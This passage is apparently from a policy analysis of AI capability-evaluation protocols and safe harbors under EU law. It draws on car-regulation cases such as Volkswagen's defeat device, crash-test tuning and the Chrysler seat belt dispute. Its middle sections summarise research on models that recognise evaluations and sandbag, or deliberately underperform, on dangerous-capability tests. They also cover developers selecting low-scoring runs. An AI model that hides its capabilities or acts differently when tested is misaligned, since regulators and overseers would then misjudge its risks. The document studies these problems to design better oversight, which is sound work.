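Even a protocol with up-to-date budgets can stop measuring what its drafters intended, because developers know its contents in advance. Suppose a standard fixed the 100 cyber tasks in the invented case, along with the attempts and tokens. A developer could then make its model do badly on those tasks while leaving it almost as useful to a hacker. Carmakers have worked with fixed official tests for decades, and their record shows how this can happen and which remedies have helped.

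### Cars that did better in the laboratory

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device". Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that the company had admitted installing it in nearly half a million vehicles.

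The cars passed the official test, so repeating it would not have exposed the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that regulators found the software after West Virginia University researchers, working with the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), raised questions about the cars' emissions in use. The EPA then told all manufacturers that it was adding extra checks for defeat devices to its own tests (Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015)).

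Europe's official carbon dioxide figures for cars became unrealistic without any software of this kind. Until 2017, the EU tested new cars in a laboratory, using a driving cycle last amended in the 1990s. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions were about 8% above the official value for cars from 2001 and 39% above for cars from 2017, although the gap stopped growing after 2015. Official emissions fell by 30% over the whole period, but estimated real emissions fell by only 10%.

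Most of the growth in the gap came from optimising cars for the test and exploiting its loopholes. For example, the laboratory simulates air and rolling resistance using values submitted by manufacturers, and these were lower than the values independent testers measured. The gap also tended to jump when a company redesigned a model. Tietge and colleagues point out that manufacturers with realistic figures were at a disadvantage, because their rivals could meet the same CO2 targets more cheaply. The gap grew much less in the United States, where independent testers routinely check cars on the road, according to ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017).

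A better laboratory test removed most of the European gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions, at least at first. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found that cars registered in 2018 emitted about 30% more than their official value under the old test, but only 8% more than under the new one. By 2023, the gap under the new test had risen to 12% in the same drivers' records. Data from built-in fuel meters, which cover more company vehicles, showed a gap of 19%.

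Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the official calculation overestimates how far people drive them on electricity. This is more an error in the test than a trick by manufacturers, but manufacturers still benefit from it. The campaign group Transport & Environment says in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that carmakers are lobbying to cancel a correction planned for 2027.

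### Taking the test onto the road

The EU added a road test for NOx, and since September 2017 new models have had to meet the limits while driving on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The published rules set the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and any trip within those ranges can count. A manufacturer therefore knows the range of conditions but has no fixed cycle to design for.

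Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the rules let a car exceed the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's scientific service, describes how this factor has fallen.

| Introduced | Conformity factor | Resulting road limit for a diesel car |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg of NOx per km |
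| 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg |

The Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road. Most of the diesels approved before a road test was required produced far more NOx than the laboratory limit, up to several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new test met its limits.

Those drives stayed within the published conditions, and T&E (2018) objected that many new models were still not clean when customers drove them. However, roadside sensors measured cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and TU Dresden (2025) concludes from these data that road testing finally brought diesel NOx into line with requirements. The road test therefore seems to have worked well, even though manufacturers knew its rules.

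### The passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which a barrier hits the outer quarter of a car's front on the driver's side. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of crashing seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side instead, at 40 miles per hour.

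Only one of the seven cars, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier side of the RAV4's cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than in the driver-side test. Seven cars is a small sample, and normal variation between crashes could explain the small differences in two of them, but not a difference of 13 inches.

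The engineers also ran an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other car. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Many manufacturers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers hit the other side in this older test, so they had a reason to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the newer test, so testers hit only one side in it, and the RAV4 was well protected against that crash only on that side.

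IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round earned good ratings.

### Cheating and lawful design

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they detected a test. Toyota instead put the RAV4's extra strength where the crash test would hit, and the car behaved the same way in every crash. IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. The European CO2 figures fall between these two cases, because much of the gap came from tolerances that the rules allowed.

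What counts as a defeat device can change. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question, ICCT re-examined older European diesels to see how many models probably had one under the court's definition.

Training a model to fail when it recognises a test would be the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. No safe harbor should cover that, however many attempts and tokens the developer used in elicitation. A developer that studies mainly the risks in the protocol and neglects the others is more like Toyota. A fine would be hard to justify in that case, and it would be better to test the other risks too.

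### Developers and known benchmarks

High scores on public benchmarks attract customers, so AI developers have a reason to tune their models to them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing training examples that closely resemble a test can have a similar effect to memorising it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that test questions can also enter training data by accident once they are public.

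Developers can benefit from selective reporting without training a model for the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It found that letting companies test several versions anonymously and keep the best tended to favour large developers.

Developers usually have an incentive to score low on a dangerous-capability test. Memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous, so an accidental leak mostly harms the developer. But a developer can select the lowest of several results as easily as the highest. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks and a model solves 53 on average, with a standard deviation of three tasks between complete runs of the test. The lowest of ten runs will average about 48, which is below the threshold. A protocol that fixes the attempts per task but not the number of complete runs allows this selection, so it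 should require developers to report every run.

Tuning against the tasks themselves is harder to spot. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a ranking based on several datasets as an election in which the datasets vote, and calculates how many of them a developer would have to train on to come first. Drafters of an elicitation protocol could similarly ask how many sets of tasks a developer would have to tune against to bring a dangerous model below the threshold. If a single published set decides the result, the developer would only have to tune against that set.

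### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models a set of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from.

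Researchers scored the models by how often they rated a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family. On some of the benchmarks, three of the newest models identified the record as a test more than 83% of the time on average.

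These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real records came from public sources and may not match any company's actual traffic. The researchers also found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could lower another model's score by up to 0.08. Even a test for evaluation awareness can therefore under-elicit if it uses the same wording for every model.

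Whether models act on this awareness is less clear. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In other experiments, altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

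Models that recognize a test may rarely say so. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this possibility, since every model it examined distinguished evaluation from real use somewhere in its internal processing.

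Most of this research is about how safely models behave, not how capable they are. Refusal is the clearest link to capability tests. If recognising a test makes a model refuse more tasks, its score will fall unless the developer uses a version with few safeguards or counts refusals as successes, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Publishing a protocol could make it easier for models to recognise a test. The protocol's task formats and standard instructions would appear in guidance, papers and code, and developers train later models on much of that text. A single format used for every official test would also be more distinctive than a varied one. The size of this effect is uncertain, because newer models may recognise tests better simply by being more capable.

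### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognises a test could also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then told the models to aim for particular accuracy levels. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging, and several closed models sandbagged markedly. The experiment shows that models can underperform when told to, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to.

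Developers could also train a model to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, including some trained to do badly on tests, and another team tried to identify those. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test to distinguish deliberate underperformance from real inability. The test uses only the sequence of results, so a regulator could apply it without access to the model.

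A fixed number of attempts offers little protection against a model that holds back. The earlier calculation, in which 59 failures ruled out a 5% success rate, assumed that the model was trying. A model that holds back can fail all 59 attempts whatever its ability. Further training is more promising, since it recovered the hidden capability best in *The Elicitation Game*. Developers therefore need more than a token budget to meet the Code's duty to minimise deception by the model during tests.

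### Keeping some of the test secret

Drafters could publish the effort a test requires but not the tasks. A developer who knows that a test allows ten attempts and 50 million tokens can plan better, but won't know from this which tasks to tune against.

| Part of the protocol | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Attempts, token budget and required techniques | Before the test |
| Risks covered, kinds of task and range of difficulty | Before the test, with a few practice tasks |
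| The tasks that count | After their last use, unless they are dangerous |
| The random draw of tasks and set-ups | After the test |

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, recommends private tests or continually refreshed questions for a similar reason. But the developer usually runs its own capability tests, so an outside evaluator or the AI Office would have to hold any secret tasks. Even then, the model normally runs on the developer's servers, which could record every task. The Commission can have logging switched off for its own evaluations, but in other tests it would be safer to assume that a task stops being secret once somebody has used it.

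Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tasks. If ten of the 100 tasks were broken, no model could score above 90, and nobody outside the evaluation would know why. An independent reviewer could check the tasks in confidence. A secret task can still look like a test, so secrecy is better at preventing developers from tuning their models to the tasks than at preventing models from recognizing that they are being tested.

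Random selection makes tuning less worthwhile, because a developer would have to prepare for the whole pool. The evaluator could draw 100 tasks from several thousand and choose one of several approved scaffolds for each. The drawback is that the score would depend partly on which tasks were drawn. A model that can solve half of a large pool will score between about 40 and 60 on most draws of 100, so it could fall above or below the threshold of 50 by luck.

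Regulators could use a tolerance like the conformity factor for cars. Two draws for such a model would differ by more than 14 tasks only about one time in 20, so a regulator could ignore smaller differences between its result and the developer's. The 39-task difference in the invented dispute would be far outside that tolerance. Drafters should put the tolerance in the legislation or give the regulator clear power to set it. In 2018, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to introduce the conformity factors itself, according to DieselNet's *EU*, though it did not rule on whether they were technically necessary.

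Rotating the tasks limits the damage from leaks, but every new set costs money and may be easier or harder than the last. Evaluators could run the same older models on both sets and adjust for the difference. They would also need to retire a set quickly if several developers had used it, since any of them could have kept a copy.

### Re-tests outside the protocol

The strongest evidence from cars supports using tests outside the official procedure. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed Volkswagen's software, and repeating the driver-side crash test would not have revealed the RAV4's weak passenger side. Before the road test took effect, ICCT's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* predicted that spot checks on randomly selected cars, combined with a wider range of driving conditions, could cut new diesels' NOx emissions from at least three times the limit to 1.2 times.

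The AI Office could run published and unpublished tasks side by side and track the difference in scores. The Commission similarly uses fuel meters to check whether the official CO2 test is still representative, according to the European Environment Agency. Suppose a model solves 22 of 100 published tasks but 45 of 100 new ones that older models find equally hard. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 23, so the Office would have good reason to suspect tuning. The gap would also help developers choose a safety margin. American regulators already correct fuel economy figures in a similar way, using factors they update periodically (ICCT 2017).

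This comparison would not catch a model that holds back on anything resembling a test, because the model would do badly on both sets. To catch such a model, the Office would need to train it further, test it on tasks closer to real use, or use evidence from incidents after release.

### Conditions the developer has not seen

It seems fair to hold a developer to test conditions it hasn't seen if it knows the range they fall within. European carmakers do not know every route an inspector might drive, but they know the permitted temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and how far a car may exceed the emissions limit. A developer could likewise know the kinds of task, the budgets and the tolerance without seeing the tasks in advance. It should receive the tasks and transcripts afterwards, in confidence if necessary, so that it can challenge a broken task or an unfair selection.

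A re-test outside the published range could still justify better safeguards. It should not lead to a penalty for breaking the protocol, and a court might accept lack of fair notice as a defence. IIHS gave manufacturers notice before it rated the passenger's side. It published passenger-side test results in 2016, warned that a rating might follow, and did not require a good or acceptable rating for its top award until its 2018 awards.

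Deliberately training a model to fail tests is different, because a developer knows it is doing this even if it hasn't seen the test conditions. A law could ban the practice outright, as American law bans defeat devices. If a model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it, the developer has not cheated, but the law could still require the developer to measure the problem and report it with the score.

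## Whether a protocol ends the dispute or moves it

A developer can follow a written protocol exactly and still face a regulator whose own version of the test gives a different result. The American government and Chrysler had such a dispute in 1995. Both had run the same official seat belt test on the same model of car, which passed when Chrysler tested it and failed when the government did.

### Where to put the metal block

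A federal standard sets how strong seat belt anchorages, the parts that fix the belts to the car, must be. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998) describes the test. Testers strap in an L-shaped metal block that represents a human pelvis and pull on it. The force rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and the anchorage must then hold for another 10 seconds.

Chrysler tested its design with the block against the seat back and certified the cars in March 1995. That July, a laboratory working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) placed the block several inches further forward to stop the buckles and webbing from breaking. An anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result, so both sides accepted the measurement. But the company refused to recall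 about 91,000 cars because it had passed using a permitted procedure.

NHTSA admitted that the standard did not specify where the block should go. The agency relied on a general notice from 1991 that normally required a car to pass at every value of any test condition a standard left open. It also argued that Chrysler should have found the range of positions in a different safety standard.

Under the American principle of fair notice, an agency cannot penalise a company for breaking a rule unless a company acting in good faith could have identified with "ascertainable certainty" what the rule required. The trial judge agreed that Chrysler had taken reasonable care and lacked proper notice, but ordered the recall anyway. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order. It saw no real difference between violating a standard and failing to comply with one, and reasoned that a recall deprives a company of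 property just as a fine does.

NHTSA's own conduct counted heavily against it. Its diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and it had tested cars that way itself. Its laboratory had also partly departed from the range that the agency now relied on, placing the block at the right distance but not at the corresponding height and angle. The court wrote that Chrysler might have needed "extraordinary intuition" or "the aid of a psychic" to satisfy NHTSA.

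A published procedure can bind the regulator as well as the company. If the AI Office published a worked example with a simple scaffold and accepted several tests that used one, it would struggle to fine a developer for doing the same, at least until it announced a change. EU courts apply a principle of legal certainty, which is similar to the American doctrine of fair notice.

The case also shows that parties can end up disputing whatever a procedure leaves open. Chrysler and NHTSA agreed on the force, its duration and the shape of the block, but went to court over where to place the block. An elicitation protocol might specify ten attempts, 50 million tokens and a named scaffold, but not whether the model can read its notes from earlier attempts. If the regulator allowed notes and the developer did not, they would dispute that instead.

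Drafters can't foresee every gap, but they can include a rule for filling gaps. NHTSA tried to supply one in its 1991 notice, which failed partly because it was too general and partly because the standard itself did not refer to the range of positions. A protocol could require developers to fill each gap with the setting that brings out the most capability, but that would bring back the open duty at every gap. It could instead let developers choose any reasonable setting if they record the choice and their reasons before the test. That fits a safe harbor better, because a developer would know when it had done enough.

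Closing a gap can also take decades. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) set zones for the block almost 26 years after the ruling. The agency had proposed a new test device in 2012, but manufacturers objected to its cost and design, and the agency turned to the idea of zones in 2015. Carmakers have until September 2027 to comply. Seat belt anchorages change slowly enough for a standard to remain useful despite that delay, but an elicitation protocol would need someone with the power to fill a gap within weeks.

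### When the standard itself is inadequate

Nobody in the Chrysler case claimed that the standard was too weak, but EU law has a procedure for that complaint. Under *Article 11 Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then consults experts and can, among other things, restrict the standard's publication in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity depends on that publication. The same rules would apply to a harmonised standard for elicitation.

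Objections are fairly common. The European Commission's *Notification system* lists more than 40 since 2013, the latest in December 2025, on products from toys to lifejackets. Companies and researchers cannot object under Article 11, so an evaluator that found a flaw in an elicitation standard would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

The Commission can reject part of a standard. It did so under a similar procedure for machinery, after one person sent the Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents with earth-moving machines in Germany. The machines followed a harmonised standard, but the Commission concluded that the standard did not give drivers a good enough view. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) removed the presumption for the clause on visibility and left the rest in place. A 2018 revision still failed to solve the problem, according to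 *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021).

The Commission could use the same approach for elicitation. If a prescribed scaffold became obsolete, the Commission could remove the presumption only for the clause that prescribes it, and developers would keep their protection under the clauses on record-keeping and the number of attempts.

#### The lawnmower that met the old standard

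A regulator may also consider a product unsafe while the standard it meets is still valid. The EU General Court's *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017) concerned an electric lawnmower that met the 2006 version of a harmonised standard. That version did not specify an exact distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. In 2013, the Latvian authorities had the mower tested against the 2010 version, which required at least 120 mm, and the laboratory measured 87 mm. The distributor withdrew the mower from sale, and in 2015 the Commission declared Latvia's action justified.

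The court annulled the Commission's decision. The 2006 version of the standard gave a presumption of conformity until the end of August 2013, because nothing in the Official Journal had ended it sooner, and manufacturers must be able to foresee how the law will apply to them. The Commission's only evidence against the mower was that it failed the newer version.

But the EU General Court added that, despite the presumption, the authorities could still have acted against the mower if they had proved that it breached the underlying safety requirements, which called for guards at an "adequate distance" from the danger zone. Nobody had tried to prove that, so the court never decided whether 87 mm was safe. In December 2018, five years after Latvia first wrote to the manufacturer, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) found Latvia's action unjustified.

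The regulator's 61 tasks are similar to the 87 mm. They show that the model fails a more demanding test, but not that the developer breached the duty it had on the day of the first test. A presumption would protect the developer unless the regulator also proved that the original test was inadequate by the standards of its time.

### The invented dispute under five baselines

The comparison assumes that the developer tested with one attempt, 2 million tokens and a simple scaffold, exactly as the relevant text required. That text is an official protocol in the first three rows of the table, which differ only in the protocol's legal status. The open duty has no such text, and in the last row the developer wrote it. The comparison also assumes that the better scaffold had been public for two months, but nobody at the developer had tried it.

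| Baseline | Who must prove what | Records that decide it | Probable winner | What remains arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive safe harbor | The developer: that it followed the protocol | Test logs and the dated protocol | Developer | Whether it followed every step |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer: that it followed the protocol. Then the regulator: that the test was still inadequate | Logs, then evidence of what other testers used | Developer, narrowly | How much evidence overcomes the presumption |
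| Floor only | The regulator: that the developer fell below the floor, or below the wider duty to test well | Logs, other testers' methods, the developer's reasons for stopping | Regulator | Everything above the floor |
| Open duty | The regulator: what the state of the art was, and that the developer fell short of it | Publications, rivals' reports, the developer's notes | Regulator on breach, less clearly on a fine | What was available on the day, and whether the developer was negligent |
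| Developer's own protocol | The regulator: that the developer departed from it | The published version and the logs | Developer | What any vague wording meant |

Under a conclusive safe harbor, the regulator's 61 tasks have no bearing on fault. The regulator's best chance of showing fault is to find a step that the developer skipped, so it would probably spend its time checking the logs.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator has to show how much of the difference came from methods a careful developer would have used. It could do this by changing one setting at a time. Two scaffolds, two numbers of attempts and two token budgets make eight combinations, and the two sides have already run two of them. At the early 2026 prices used for the earlier estimates, the other six would cost about $19,000 in tokens.

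If these tests showed that the better scaffold alone would have raised the developer's score from 22 to 45, that would be good evidence of under-elicitation, because the model could have solved 23 more tasks without more attempts or tokens. The developer could reply that 45 is still below its threshold of 50, so a better test would not have changed its decision to release the model. That reply is weak if the developer's safety margin was more than five tasks. But two months is a short time for every careful tester to adopt a new scaffold, so the presumption might still hold.

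If the protocol is only a floor, the evidence is the same, but meeting the floor creates no presumption that the testing was adequate, so the regulator probably wins. Meeting a low floor is some evidence of care, but it would be hard to defend one attempt per task, using a scaffold that a public alternative easily beat, as good testing. A floor is most useful when a developer falls below it. If this one had required ten attempts per task, the logs would have been enough to settle the case, because they would show that the developer made only one.

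The fourth row is closest to the current situation in the EU, where most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The regulator could probably show that the test fell short of the state of the art. But a fine also requires negligence or intent. The developer has a better argument on that point, because its staff may have had good reason not to know about a two-month-old scaffold. It would have a much weaker excuse for allowing only one attempt.

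The developer wins the dispute under its own protocol because it promised so little. In the EU, the AI Office could still rely on Article 55 of the AI Act.

### If the developer knew of the better scaffold

Now suppose that the developer's product team had used the better scaffold for a month before the first test, and that the safety team knew about it.

Under the open duty or a floor, this makes the regulator's case much easier. The regulator no longer has to prove what the rest of the field was using, and a court could easily find negligence, or even intent if the safety team chose the simple scaffold to keep the score down. The rebuttable presumption would probably fail too, since the regulator could prove from the developer's own records that it had a better method available.

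The same fact might not affect the outcome under a conclusive safe harbor, unless the law included an exception for known better methods, like the one suggested earlier for outdated protocols. With that exception, the regulator would probably win.

A developer's own protocol would still protect it from a claim that it broke its promise, even if it knew of a better scaffold. But if the developer had made reassuring public statements about the model, that knowledge would make the statements harder to defend as reasonable under SB 53.

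A company can know of a better method without knowing that the law requires it. Chrysler had reinforced the anchorages in cars built after May 15, 1995, about two months before the government's test, and the D.C. Circuit did not treat this as evidence that the company knew where the block should go. Drafters who want a developer to lose protection when it knows of a better method should say so in the text, because a court might not infer it.

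Concealing the knowledge is a separate risk under EU law, and a safe harbor for testing should not cover false answers. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the AI Office asked for the developer's results and the developer left out that its product team had already solved 45 of the tasks, it could be fined even if the test was adequate.

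### What the two sides would still argue about

No protocol can remove every dispute, even one with a conclusive safe harbor. The two sides can still disagree about whether the developer followed the protocol, which version applied, whether it covered the risk and what the developer knew.

EU courts can be strict about whether a company followed a standard. In *Brunswick Bowling Products v Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered machines for setting up bowling pins that Sweden had banned. The manufacturer relied on a harmonised standard that required walkways 500 mm wide, but its own were 190 mm wide. The court held that a manufacturer that chooses a standard must apply it correctly and in full, or show that another solution is equally safe. The manufacturer argued that authorities in Denmark, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom had found the machines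 compliant, but their views did not bind Sweden.

A developer could lose its protection over a much smaller departure. Suppose it completed ten attempts on 97 tasks, but crashes meant it completed only eight attempts on each of the other three. On a strict reading, it did not follow the protocol, although the missing attempts could have added at most three tasks to its score. A protocol should therefore state how many failed runs are allowed and when the developer must repeat them. The bowling case also suggests that a favourable report from another country's evaluators would not stop the AI Office from reaching its own conclusion.

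The lawnmower case depended on which version of the standard applied. The Official Journal's table had a column for the date an old version stopped giving protection, but the date for the 2006 version was missing, so the court had to work it out from a footnote and the standards body's withdrawal date. An elicitation protocol could avoid this argument by printing an end date for each version and requiring developers to record which version they are using before they start testing.

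Disputes about coverage are harder to prevent. Suppose the protocol tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in single programs, and the re-test shows that the model can break into a whole company network. The developer would argue that it had tested for cyber risk as the protocol required, and the regulator would reply that the protocol covered only one kind of attack. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, so the regulator might well win. Drafters could list the risks that a protocol leaves out, but the list would miss any capability that nobody had thought of.

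If the safe harbor has an exception for known better methods, the two sides can also argue about what the developer knew, though a list of facts that count as knowledge would narrow that argument.

Apart from those about coverage, these disputes are mostly easier to decide than an argument over the state of the art, because people can settle many of them by checking logs and dated documents. Moving the dispute to these questions saves a good deal of time, even if the dispute continues.

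### Past fault and present correction

The regulator now has evidence that the model can solve 61 tasks, whichever side wins the argument over the first test. The law can separate what the developer should have done six months ago from what it must do now.

| | The first test | The new result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer test well enough at the time? | Is the model too risky in its current form? |
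| Main evidence | Logs, the protocol then in force, methods then available | The re-test, and what a misuse actor could do with the capability |
| Possible consequence | A fine or damages for poor testing | Stronger safeguards, restricted access, withdrawal or recall |
| Effect of a safe harbor for testing | Removes or reduces liability | None |

American car safety law makes a similar distinction. NHTSA can seek a recall because a car does not comply with a standard or because it has a safety defect, and a car can have a defect without breaking any standard. The government never claimed that the Chrysler cars had a safety defect, so when its argument about the standard failed, it had no other basis for the recall. Chrysler no longer had to finish the repairs it had begun under the trial judge's order. A regulator that can correct a product only by proving a breach may therefore be unable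 to get the product fixed if it fails to prove one.

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 without first proving a breach. A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request can be fined for that alone (ai-act-law.eu). If a developer had a conclusive safe harbor for its first test but ignored a request for stricter safeguards after the re-test, the safe harbor would not protect it, because the fine would be for its inaction after the new result.

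The AI Office would still need to separate the two questions in its decisions. In the lawnmower case, the Commission argued that its decision only prevented future sales, so it did not matter whether the mower had met the rules in 2013. The EU General Court disagreed, because the decision confirmed a finding about mowers already sold, and that finding damaged the manufacturer's reputation. If the AI Office justified new safeguards by claiming that the developer had tested badly, and the developer successfully defended its first test, the safeguards might be overturned too. It would be safer to base the request only on the 61 tasks and the harm they make possible.

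A developer could still contest the new result. It might argue that the model found answers online, or that no realistic attacker could afford the regulator's set-up. Chrysler checked NHTSA's result by repeating the test the following month, but an AI developer might find that harder. The European Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, while under its procedural regulation the right to see the file begins only with the preliminary findings. The Commission could therefore ask a developer to restrict its model before the developer has a right to see how the regulator tested it. The Commission could solve this by sharing the scaffold and a sample of transcripts with the request, in confidence if necessary.

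Separating the two questions does not help people harmed in the six months between the tests. New safeguards come too late for them, and if the safe harbor also covers private lawsuits, they cannot recover damages by proving that the developer should have tested harder. Legislators could limit the safe harbor to regulatory fines, or keep a compensation fund that pays regardless of fault.

Correction also depends on the developer still controlling the model. If the developer has published the weights, users already have copies, and asking it to restrict access would achieve little. Liability for the first test might then be the only effective remedy, which strengthens the case for denying open-weight models a conclusive safe harbor or requiring a much more demanding protocol before their release.
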